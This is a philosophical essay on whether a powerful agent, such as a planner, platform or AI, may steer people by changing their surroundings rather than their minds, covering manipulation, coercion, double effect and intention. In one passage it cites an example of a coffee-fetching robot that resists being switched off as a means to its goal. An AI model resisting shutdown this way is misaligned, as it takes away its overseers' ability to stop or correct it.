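# Optimising people and optimising the world they react to: the moral difference for powerful agents

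## The distinction and the cases that test it

Moral and political philosophers distinguish between influencing people by working on their minds and influencing them by changing the circumstances in which they act. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre can run a campaign that makes drivers ashamed of driving, or it can narrow the roads and add buses. Either way, some people leave the car at home. The distinction matters most when one party, such as a government, a large online platform, a god or a highly capable AI system, has far more power than the people it affects. Is it acceptable for such an agent to change only the world around people and let them respond, when working on their choices directly is not?

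Many people lean towards thinking that there is a moral difference between optimising people and optimising the world they react to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and what a good future would be like, states this intuition bluntly in *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for anyone imagining a utopia. He writes that tampering with minds and personalities is far more fraught than tampering with bodies and environments, so one should look first for something to change in the environment. Related older ideas include Rousseau's contrast between dependence on things and dependence on men. But Yudkowsky also warns against a world in which citizens are "the pawns of more powerful gods", and a god could make people pawns by arranging everything around them, without directly altering anyone's mind. It is not obvious how to reconcile these two concerns.

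An optimiser is an agent or process that selects, from the actions open to it, the one that scores highest on some goal, as a navigation app does when it compares roads and picks the quickest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a narrower definition, which requires a system to search through options and to have an explicit internal representation of its objective. Under both definitions, something can serve a purpose well without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimiser is the person who searched through possible tools and chose the cap. Similarly, a bridge may redirect thousands of people every morning without optimising anything, so any moral complaint about it has to be directed at whoever chose it.

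A powerful agent is an optimiser that can predict and change people's circumstances far better than those people can predict or resist the agent. People's surroundings are everything outside their minds that affects what they can do and how difficult or expensive it is: objects, prices, rules and physical layout. Examples include a locked door and a bus fare.

### Four cases

Take a city divided by a river, and a planner with the money and authority to change how people cross it.

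In the first case, the planner builds a bridge so that lorries can reach the port. Commuters start using it too, which changes their morning habits and, after a few years, where some of them work and shop. The planner may have expected all of this, but it played no part in the decision to build the bridge.

In the second case, the planner builds the same bridge on the same spot. The planner wants commuters to cross there in the morning and chooses the spot because it will get them to do so.

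In the third case, the planner sends each commuter a message tailored to that person's weaknesses instead of building anything. For example, a man who dreads being late gets a warning about delays on his usual road, while a woman who hates to stand out learns how many of her neighbours have already switched.

In the fourth case, a news service chooses the stories its editors judge important. Over the years, its readers lose patience with long reports and acquire a taste for conflict. The service has changed what its readers want, though nobody there chose a story for that effect.

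These cases differ in route and aim. The route is how influence reaches a person's conduct, either through their surroundings or through their beliefs, desires or reasoning. The aim concerns whether the optimiser chose its action partly to produce people's reactions, as a goal or as a means. A result that played no part in the choice is a side effect, even if someone foresaw it.

| | People's reactions are a side effect | People's reactions are part of the aim |
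|---|---|---|
| **Through their surroundings** | (a) The freight bridge: commuters change their habits | (b) The commuter bridge: the planner picks the site for the response it will draw |
| **Through their beliefs, desires or reasoning** | (d) The news service: readers' tastes change, and nobody selected for that | (c) The fitted messages: each plays on one commuter's weaknesses |

The usual comparison, between the freight bridge and the fitted messages, cannot show that changing surroundings is better than changing minds, because the two cases differ in both route and aim. Most people will find the bridge harmless and the messages objectionable, but the messages may be worse because they work on the commuters' minds, because the planner was after the commuters' reactions in the first place, or for both reasons. The commuter bridge and the news service separate route from aim. Someone who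 thinks route is what counts should be comfortable with the commuter bridge and worried about the news service, while someone who puts the weight on aim should have the reverse reaction.

### Telling route and aim apart in practice

The same trick can influence one person by changing their beliefs and another by changing their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a malingerer wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He feigns a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes it, takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist on duty is not fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds, so she does. The malingerer influenced the officer through a false belief, but he influenced the psychiatrist without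 impairing her judgement, by creating a situation in which the rules left her only one option.

Other cases are harder to classify. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level changes the customers' surroundings, but they can still reach the cake about as easily as before. If the fruit now sells better, it is probably because the layout has caught their attention. The distinction between the rows of the table therefore needs more work than the bridge and the messages suggest.

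There is a fairly sharp test for aim. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a definition of intention that applies to both people and AI systems. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, supposing that action were also certain to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would happily not water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the car were going to be wrecked anyway, he would still have his reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money, and the destruction of the car is a side effect.

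The test gives different results for the two bridges, even though they may be identical and in the same place. If commuters would change their habits in the same way without a bridge, the freight planner would still build one, because the lorries have to reach the port. The other planner would no longer have a reason to prefer that site, and any site with the same effect on commuters would do as well.

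Two refinements matter for planners, who seldom have a single motive. First, means count as intended along with ends. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends every necessary step on the way, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. So if the lorries can get through only because commuters will abandon the old road, the freight planner is relying on the commuters' reaction and therefore intends it. Second, an outcome can be intended without being the whole reason for acting. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no one of these reasons would have been enough alone. She intends all three outcomes, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation. Similarly, a planner who chooses a site partly for its cheap foundations and partly for the commuters' response intends that response if both reasons were needed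 to prefer the site.

The test is for classifying reasons for acting, not for assigning blame, and Bob is hardly blameless over the car. Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

### Coercion and manipulation

Two more words come up constantly in this debate, and neither matches a cell of the table.

Coercion is getting someone to act by making the alternatives unacceptable, usually by threat. A landlord who tells a tenant to drop her complaint or be out by Friday is coercing her. Kiener's *Coercion* describes the robber's "Your money or your life" as arranging the victim's situation so that he must hand over the money to stay alive. The robber changes the victim's options but not his ability to reason about them, and handing over the wallet is the sensible response. This is a problem for the view that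 influencing people is acceptable as long as it changes only their surroundings. The robbery resembles the commuter bridge case in both route and aim.

According to Kiener, almost all theorists hold that only a person or a group can coerce, so a flood that closes every road but one coerces nobody. A planner who closed the same roads to force people onto the last one might well be coercing them. Some theorists think even an offer can coerce. On David Zimmerman's account, it does so when the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. An agent with wide control over people's surroundings could do this on a very large scale, even though each offer would look like a favour.

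Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and people usually think it misuses the way a person decides. A familiar example is a mother who makes her grown son feel guilty about spending one holiday elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about what else defines manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each seems to exclude clear cases or include innocent ones. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. If it does, the news service does not manipulate its readers, whatever effect it has had on them.

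The fitted messages are a plausible case of manipulation on most of these views. But a teacher falls in the same cell, because she works on her pupils' beliefs and chooses her lessons for that effect. A speed bump likewise shares a cell with the robber. The table can therefore show which difference an argument relies on, but it can't give the right answer about a case.

### Why power matters

Ordinary life seldom tests these distinctions severely, because ordinary agents foresee so little. Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* describes optimisation as the ability to "squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering". A human helper can do this only loosely, because she cannot work out every connection between what the other person might do and what would result. That person therefore still has room to steer the outcome.

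A much stronger agent can leave a person no influence over the outcome. In the essay, an immensely powerful AI forecasts that a certain person, left alone, will earn $999,750. It wants him to have at least a million, so it gives him $250 and goes away. On one view, he earned 99.975 per cent of the money himself. On another, he steered nothing, because if he had been going to sit idle, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the full million. The essay takes the second view, which it connects to a wish not to be optimised too hard by an outside agent. On either view, the AI never touched his mind, but chose one very small change to his surroundings in order to fix the result.

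Foresight also makes it harder to avoid aiming at people's reactions. Suppose the freight planner has ten sites that serve the lorries equally well and a reliable forecast of what every commuter will do under each. An ordinary planner, without the forecast, could pick one and honestly say that the commuters played no part in the choice. If the freight planner breaks the tie by comparing the commuters' reactions, this becomes the commuter bridge case. Drawing lots avoids aiming at those reactions, but it means ignoring knowledge that one of the sites would, say, ruin a street of shops.

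Commuters will react to the bridge wherever it goes, but that doesn't settle whether a planner may choose the site for the reaction it will produce. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, have argued that when influence is unavoidable, choosing it can be no worse than leaving it to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is bound to bump into people in a crowded subway car and uses that fact to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Jones isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but Jones harms his rival, while a planner may pick the site that commuters themselves would have voted for, so the case doesn't show that all deliberate influence is wrong.

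*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on how to build AI systems that do not manipulate people, raises a more radical worry. It argues that the better an agent can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether the agent has manipulated them or left them free, because even their deepest desires have causes in their biology and situation that the agent can see and act on. The essay considers a remedy that restricts what the AI aims at, letting it provide information without optimising for what people end up wanting. The objection is that nobody explains a hard idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe is bound up with what they want. If that is correct, an agent that did not aim to influence people's minds at all would be a poor teacher.

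The four cases raise five questions. Does it matter that the commuter bridge works through concrete and travel times while the messages work through fear and embarrassment, if the same people end up crossing at the same place? Does it matter that one planner wanted the commuters to change their habits and the other only knew that they would? Does either difference still hold for an agent that forecasts almost perfectly and has a thousand sites to choose from? If the commuters react and a street of shops goes out of business, is the planner responsible, or are the people who stopped shopping there? Finally, if the planner has behaved well on all these counts but can move the bridge again tomorrow, and change the roads and fares too, do the commuters have grounds for complaint?

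## Changing a person's options and changing how the person decides

The philosopher Joseph Raz drew this contrast in an influential way in his book *The Morality of Freedom*. He held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A robber removes the option of walking home with both money and life. A shop assistant who plays on a customer's fear of looking poor gets the customer to buy an expensive coat, even though the cheaper one is still available at the same price.

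Most people think she has a legitimate complaint, which she would not have if her options were all that mattered. It is harder to say what the complaint is.

Any harm the purchase does her can't be the whole explanation, because some manipulation benefits its target. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a patient who refuses his heart medicine. A nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though the medicine greatly reduces his chance of another heart attack.

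Another explanation appeals to autonomy. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) uses the political theorist Robert Goodin's notion of a "putative will", the choice someone would have made without the interference. Good arguments can change that choice too, but they bring it closer to the facts or to what the person cares about most. The shop assistant's remarks change it without doing either. In Noggle's terms, manipulating a person undermines her autonomy in forming her will, while closing an option limits her ability to act on a will she has already formed for herself.

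Sarah Buss doubts that loss of autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. Manipulators usually rely on the target to make her own choice rather than taking the choice away from her, and an autonomous person might not reject all manipulation, since it is common in courtship. One can reply that a customer with a false belief about a coat is less able to get what she wants, which is some loss of autonomy. A harder case is a woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This probably increases her autonomy overall, yet it would have been better if the friend had found an honest way to help. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can say that she loses some autonomy in the short term, but this seems to leave out what is uncomfortable about the friend's conduct.

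That discomfort may come from the way the friend treats her. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons, rather than switching it off, and gets her to respond badly or for the wrong reason. This is probably the best explanation of the customer's complaint, but it doesn't mean that every attempt to use people's responses is wrong. The planner of the commuter bridge also counts on commuters to respond to reasons, but gives them a real reason to cross there, and they do well to act on it.

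Raz may not have thought that the two wrongs were so far apart. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reads his account of autonomy as deeply relational. If someone's autonomy depends on how others treat her, and not only on the choices open to her, then the robber and the shop assistant are alike in trying to put their own will in place of hers. The same essay disputes Raz's claim that bad options do not matter for the value of autonomy. If Raz is right, a planner who removes only bad options takes away nothing of value to people's autonomy, but if he is wrong, even that planner has something to justify.

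### What makes an influence manipulative

Raz's phrase leaves open what it is to pervert a decision. Perhaps it is to bypass the person's reason, as a hidden message to drink Coke would if subliminal advertising worked as people commonly imagine, which it almost certainly doesn't. But ordinary manipulators need their victims to think. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate, very sceptical about God, who quotes Scripture at his rallies to attract religious voters. He wants them to infer that he is like them, so his plan depends on their reasoning.

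A weaker version is that manipulation undermines reason without bypassing it. This fits another of Gorin's cases, where a man who has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre stirs up his companion's compulsive urge to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play. But if undermining reason means influencing someone by anything other than reasons, this version counts far too much as manipulation. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is almost no evidence of what they are like on other days, and hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

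Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of how it works and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits the effects of wording and layout that most people never notice, but it doesn't fit guilt well. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, who thinks she should save her money, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, so she cancels. Janice may know what he is doing and how, even while it works on her. Some philosophers have therefore required only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. But a teenager can manipulate by nagging for a new phone without hiding what he wants.

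On a third view, manipulation is a kind of trickery that need not involve lies. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with settings that we regard as ideal. Beliefs should be true and people should attend to the relevant ones, desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This explains how Iago can manipulate Othello partly with facts, since a true but irrelevant fact can misdirect his attention. It also explains why some sulking is manipulative. Suppose Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows which food he prefers, so he need not change her beliefs about that, but he hopes that sympathy will make her give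 his preference more weight than their agreement allows.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. Suppose an adviser persuades a president to approve cruel policies by pointing out that they will help him win re-election. The adviser may be making the president more selfish than he ought to be, but appealing to someone's interests is not necessarily manipulation. Barnhill therefore adds that the lapse must be of a kind that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the target's interest. Even with this change, the trickery account does not obviously cover nagging or peer pressure. A parent who buys the phone to stop a child's nagging may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings.

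Those cases suggest that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about informed consent in medicine, give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The pressure account explains this case well, but it explains little about Iago's manipulation of Othello, because Iago puts no pressure on Othello to believe him. Most of the account's supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

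Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why a single word covers both. Noggle has since proposed that both work by getting people to make mistakes, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement. Michael Klenk instead explains manipulation by the manipulator's carelessness about whether the influence gives the target good reasons. Others, including Felicia Ackerman, doubt that any definition will fit. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of it. Anyone who objects to the fitted messages would then have to say what is wrong with those messages in particular, because calling them manipulative would not be enough.

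### When only the surroundings change

Barnhill reports that Faden and Beauchamp are among several theorists who distinguish between influencing a person directly and manipulating her by changing the options available to her. On that usage, a planner can manipulate people without changing anyone's beliefs.

Joel Rudinow's story about the man who wants a hospital bed is the standard example. In the original version, which Noggle quotes, the admitting officer turns the man away, and the man announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the hospital will have to admit him. When the police bring him back, the officer knows exactly what the man has done, so the influence on the officer is neither hidden nor a trick.

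What do the competing accounts imply about influence that works only by changing people's surroundings? Suppose the planner closes the old road so that commuters will use the new bridge, and does nothing else.

| Account of manipulation | Is closing the old road manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing or undermining reason | No. Commuters see that the road is shut and sensibly go another way. |
| Hidden influence | Only if commuters do not understand how the planner is steering them. The political theorist Alan Ware's version explicitly covers restricted alternatives. |
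| Trickery | Only if the closure misleads them, as a sign announcing imaginary roadworks would. |
| Pressure | Perhaps, if avoiding the bridge has become costly enough. But then a high toll might be manipulation too. |

The answer that depends on secrecy is the least satisfying. Noggle considers gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts so that its opponents win fewer seats than their share of the vote would suggest. Parties have reason to disguise this, but a party that does it openly wins the same seats. If gerrymandering is wrong, it is more likely because the party used what was supposed to be an administrative task to take power it had no right to. Likewise, publishing the planner's motives would be an improvement, but the road would still be closed.

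Gerrymandering also differs from Rudinow's case in that the party doesn't need anyone to decide differently. The man on the water tower had to change the officer's decision, whereas new boundaries turn the same votes into a different result. An agent with enough control over rules and procedures can sometimes get the outcome it wants without influencing anybody's conduct, so an assurance that it leaves people's minds alone would be worth very little.

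In his 1996 paper, Noggle classed Rudinow's case as "maneuvering" rather than manipulation. He compared maneuvering to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. He later distinguished traps from tricks. A trap closes options, while a trick gets someone to pick one option without removing the others, though a trap often needs a trick to lure the victim in. The distinction describes the two ways of influencing someone well, but it doesn't show that one is morally better, since a person caught in a trap is no better off because they can still think clearly.

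Barnhill draws the line elsewhere, in a place that seems more useful. She distinguishes influence that produces a poor response from influence that changes the situation so that the response the influencer wants becomes the ideal one. Suppose a couple are arguing about a camping trip, and one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go. The children cheer. Agreeing to go may now be the right thing to do, because refusing would disappoint them. Barnhill calls this manipulation of a situation. Now suppose a homeowner bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, knowing the smell will make them more willing to make an offer. Although the homeowner has changed only the air in the house, Barnhill groups this with the guilt trip, as manipulation of a person. She doesn't think a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window to attract passers-by is manipulating anyone, presumably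 because the smell of cookies is a fair reason to buy cookies but a poor one to buy a house.

The homeowner and the baker use the same physical means, so the means can't explain why Barnhill judges them differently. Other examples raise the same difficulty. Iago changes the surroundings by planting a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, but the handkerchief works by supporting a false belief. Someone who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way does change his friend's options, since she can no longer do as she likes and keep him as a friend. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the threat interferes with her psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief interferes with Othello's.

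Nearly all influence through surroundings also passes through beliefs. A commuter has to notice a barrier before she turns round. A real barrier differs from a convincing painting of one because it gives her a true belief about a real obstacle. A defender of the route view would do better to rely on that difference than on whether the planner used concrete or words.

### The cafeteria and the argument from inevitability

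The cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is harder to classify than any of these. This is a nudge, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, meant nudges to help people choose better. The cake is still within easy reach, so the manager hasn't interfered with customers' options in any way that Raz would care about. Any complaint they have must be about how they decide.

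Whether the layout is manipulative depends on which account of manipulation we use. It puts no pressure on anyone. It is probably a hidden influence, though a notice by the till could change that. Whether it is trickery depends on the customer. Noggle's ideal is that people attend to what is relevant, and a customer who wants to eat better is not paying too much attention to the fruit when she sees it first. But the fruit may distract someone who came in on her birthday wanting cake.

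Many discussions of nudges try to sort acceptable psychological mechanisms from unacceptable ones, so far without agreement. Two examples from Gorin suggest that sorting mechanisms may not be enough. Both rely on the fact that people react differently to the same odds when they hear them as chances of survival and as chances of death. In the first, a ninety-year-old woman insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He doesn't intend to provide it but wants to spare her feelings, so he tells her truthfully that ten per cent of patients do not survive it, without mentioning that ninety per cent do. She decides against it. In the second, a doctor uses the same effect to help a severely depressed patient choose in line with her own considered judgement, which her illness would otherwise have made difficult. The same mechanism works against the first patient's values and supports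 the second's.

Defenders of nudges can argue that some influence is inevitable, since the manager has to put something at eye level and a doctor has to mention either survival or death first. The political scientist William Riker made a similar argument about the chairman of a flying club, who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the aircraft he preferred. Different voting procedures would have produced different winners, and no procedure was neutral. Since the chairman had to choose one, Riker saw no reason for him to choose one that worked against him.

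The same excuse would not have justified Jones in shoving his rival out of the crowded subway car. Noggle makes a related point in response to Riker, who extends his argument to electoral boundaries. There may be no uniquely correct map, but it does not follow that a map that shuts out a group of voters is as legitimate as one that represents them in proportion to their numbers.

These replies show that inevitability can't serve as a general justification. If it justified the placement of the fruit, it would also justify putting sweets at the eye level of small children, because something has to go there too. The argument does show that customers can't complain merely that the layout influenced them, since any layout would have. They can still ask why the manager chose this one. Health, profit and a poll of the customers are very different reasons, and a Kantian might ask whether the customers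 could have consented to the one the manager would give. The fact that some layout is unavoidable doesn't settle these questions about the manager's reasons and the customers' own wishes.

### Limits set by nature and limits set by people

If a landslide buries one of two roads to town, people have to use the other, but nobody has steered them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that an act remains voluntary when facts of nature narrow the alternatives, but that when other people narrow them, it is voluntary only if those people acted within their rights.

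So a driver who takes the remaining road after the landslide does so voluntarily. She also acts voluntarily if instead the other road's owner has closed it, as he was entitled to do, but not if a gang with no right to the road has blocked it. Her journey and her reasoning are the same in all three cases.

Nozick's view has some merit. Other people's choices narrow everyone's options all the time, and most of this is not force. If someone loses the job he wanted to a better candidate and accepts another, it would be odd to say that the winner forced him to take it. Nozick's view explains why this is not force, since the winner had a right to apply. It also implies that changing people's surroundings is not automatically harmless, because a planner needs a right to change them.

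G. A. Cohen objected that this account is circular. Nozick explains justice partly by freedom, since he holds that a society is just when nobody violates anyone's rights, that is, when nobody coerces anyone or restricts their freedom. But he also holds that a limit restricts someone's freedom only when it violates their rights, so he explains neither freedom nor justice independently of the other.

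The objection matters because libertarians defend a distribution of property by showing that it arose through voluntary exchange. If "voluntary" already means that everyone kept within their rights, then the voluntariness of an exchange can't help to show that the rights were fair in the first place. A libertarian could avoid this circularity by settling independently what rights people have, but then those rights alone would justify the distribution, and calling the exchanges voluntary would add nothing. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that defences of the unrestricted market depend on this kind of moralised definition of voluntariness, which includes a judgement about right and wrong.

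The definition also has strange results. Prison guards act within their rights when they lock up a justly convicted burglar, so it seems to follow that he stays in his cell voluntarily. It is more natural to say that the guards force him to stay and are justified in doing so. Nozick's theory of property also allows people with no special merit to set the terms on which others use a resource, because someone may simply have transferred that right to them. An agent that had lawfully acquired every road into a city could then close all but one, and everyone who used the remaining road would count as using it voluntarily.

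Allen Wood has warned against the same mistake with manipulation. As Jongepier and Klenk explain his argument, people often say that social media are bad because they are manipulative, and this sounds informative. That claim would explain nothing if "manipulative" just meant "influencing people in a bad way". Words like "forced" and "manipulated" are more useful in moral argument when they describe what someone did, so that we can ask whether it was wrong.

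A better account of voluntariness would therefore leave rights out. It could ask whether a person did something because she had no acceptable alternative, regardless of who or what had removed the others. By that standard, the driver's choice is as voluntary after the landslide as it is after the owner's closure or the gang's blockade. The three cases differ in whom she can blame. Friedrich Hayek instead defined coercion by whose purposes the coerced person ends up serving. Neither approach implies that people are free just because someone has changed only the world around them.

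### Pressure from outside and argument from within

The route still partly explains the intuition that minds deserve more protection than surroundings. Someone who finds a road closed can usually see what has happened, compare the remaining ways to work and complain to the council. She keeps the judgement she needs to object. If the planner has instead played on her dread of being late, she may mistake the result for her own opinion and see nothing to object to. This is a good reason for special caution about influencing minds, but it doesn't always hold. Janice could see exactly what her father was doing, and drivers may never learn why a road was closed.

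The distinction also doesn't excuse treating people badly by changing their surroundings. Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be so that people give up on it. Suppose a company lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them telephone during office hours to cancel. Customers who put off the call have correctly judged that it will be a nuisance, and the company is relying on that judgement. They can still cancel, but the company has wronged them by making it unreasonably hard.

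It is also not wrong in itself to influence what someone believes or feels. Barnhill pairs the story of Janice's holiday with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill does not count this as manipulation, although the father's influence is repeated, emotional and aimed at changing what she does. Guilt is the right thing to feel about embezzlement, though not about a trip to Brazil. A teacher's influence on her pupils can be innocent for the same reason, if she gives them true beliefs and good grounds for holding them.

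Gorin also argues that one person can manipulate another using only sound arguments, which would mean that good arguments do not always make direct influence acceptable. In his example, Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will accept them and kill himself, which he does. James tells no lies, exploits no bias and leaves Jacques free to reflect for as long as he likes.

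James chose his arguments for what Jacques would do once he believed them. An honest atheist could have given Jacques the same arguments in the same words and left him equally well informed, so one might answer that James is a murderous cousin rather than a manipulator. Even if that is right, the difference between James and the atheist is still in why James chose the arguments, which is what matters here.

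## Aiming at people's reactions and merely foreseeing them

Like James and the honest atheist, the planners of the two bridges do the same thing for different reasons. If aim makes the moral difference, the planner who chose the site to bring about the commuters' response has something to justify that the freight planner doesn't, even though the bridges are identical and the same people cross them.

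### Double effect

Philosophers have mostly discussed this idea in connection with killing. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life rather than to kill, and uses no more force than he needs.

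The standard modern example is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber attacks a city in order to kill civilians and break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill people who live nearby. Even if the two raids kill the same number of civilians, many people think only the tactical bomber could be acting permissibly. Joseph Mangan's 1949 statement of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or indifferent in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing it.

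The last condition matters because people often treat "I foresaw it but didn't intend it" as an excuse. A doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying she intended only to stop the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to look for less harmful ways of reaching the same goal, and Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk or hardship themselves to reduce the harm. So the freight planner can't excuse the ruin of a street of shops as unintended if another site would serve the lorries equally well.

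The doctrine counts only against using harm as a means, so the freight planner may still compare sites by how commuters would react if the aim is to avoid harm, even though comparing sites this way is what distinguished the commuter bridge from the freight bridge. A planner who rejects a site because commuters would desert the shops there is trying to spare somebody a loss, which is a precaution the doctrine requires.

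### Direct and indirect agency

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, shifted attention from the harm to the people who suffer it. In his version, the moral difference depends on whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve the plan. If that involvement also harms them, he calls it harmful direct agency. Agency is indirect if the agent has no such use for the victims, or if what the agent intends for them isn't what harms them. The terror bomber needs civilians under the bombs, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if everyone nearby had left.

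*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) also describes a pair of Quinn's cases that don't involve war. Doctors facing a dangerous disease don't have the resources to treat everybody. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, so that their supplies go further. In the other, they leave the patients who are harder to cure untreated in order to watch how the disease develops. These patients go untreated in both versions, but the doctors benefit from their illness only in the second.

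Quinn thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm, though he doesn't think it is always wrong. His broadly Kantian reason is that an agent who harms people directly treats them as if they were there for the agent's purposes. If people can be useful to a goal only by sacrificing their lives, their bodies or their freedom, Quinn thinks they should normally serve it only if they choose to.

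According to *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), a blog summary of his article, he also separates exploiting people from removing them as obstacles. One way to tell these apart is to imagine that the people had never been there. The terror bomber's plan would be impossible without his victims, so he exploits them. Someone who wants people out of the way would already have what they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives a milder example, in which an usher at a concert shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall through the balcony railing. The usher shoves the spectator for a purpose but doesn't use her, because the spectator contributes nothing to the rescue.

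Quinn considers exploiting people harder to justify than getting them out of the way. Planners do both. A planner who sites a bridge so that commuters will walk past shops whose rents the city collects is relying on the commuters' presence. A planner who puts a heavy charge on cars so that lorries can move faster would be happiest if there were no commuters. Both aim at people's reactions, and it isn't clear that the first treats people worse, since a family that could no longer afford to live near the port might well have preferred to be useful to the planners.

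### A calculation with two bridges

We can often infer a planner's reasons more easily from how they compare options than from what they say. Suppose the city can afford one of two bridges, and its engineers estimate how many hours of travel each would save per day.

| | Bridge A | Bridge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved if commuters behave as they do now | 100 | 90 |
| Further hours saved because drivers switch to trains | 0 | 20 |
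| Total | 100 | 110 |

A planner who ignores people's reactions picks A, which saves 100 hours to B's 90, but one who counts them picks B, which then saves 110 hours to A's 100. B's only advantage is that drivers will respond to it by taking the train, so whoever chooses B on these figures is using that response as a means of saving time.

Ward and colleagues' test for intention gives the same answer. If drivers were going to switch to trains whichever bridge the city built, A would save 120 hours and B only 110, and the planner would want A after all. The switch was therefore part of the reason for choosing B. Merely looking at reactions isn't enough to make them part of the aim. If the switch had been worth five hours instead of twenty, B would have totalled 95, and the planner would have built A with or without the forecast. (AI researchers have a formal counterpart to ignoring reactions,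 called path-specific objectives, which leave the effects that run through chosen routes out of an action's score.)

Double effect and Quinn's distinction are both about harm, so neither applies to the planner who chose B if the drivers who switch are glad to be on the train. The case changes if the 20 hours is a net figure. Suppose people who keep driving gain 30 hours because the traffic is thinner, while those who switch lose 10, because the train is slower and they take it only since B's approach road replaced their car park. The planner has then involved the people who switch in a plan that leaves them worse off, because their involvement helps those who keep driving. This is much closer to what Quinn objects to, though a loss of ten hours a day across a city is small and might be easy to justify.

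The calculation also shows why aiming at reactions can't be wrong in itself. A traffic light is useful only if drivers stop when it turns red. A price rations bread by leading some people to buy less of it. A speed bump would only damage cars if drivers didn't slow down for it, so a city that ignored their reactions would never install one. Anyone who objects to B only because the planner counted on people's responses must also object to traffic lights, prices and speed bumps.

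Some acts that aim at people's reactions seem acceptable even though they burden those people. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) gives the example of a summons for jury duty. The court deliberately involves the juror in its business and restricts her liberty, but hardly anyone thinks this is objectionable in the way terror bombing is. Quinn's answer was that direct agency makes an act worse only when the act would violate someone's rights anyway. A summons violates no right, so the court's intention to involve the juror doesn't make it worse.

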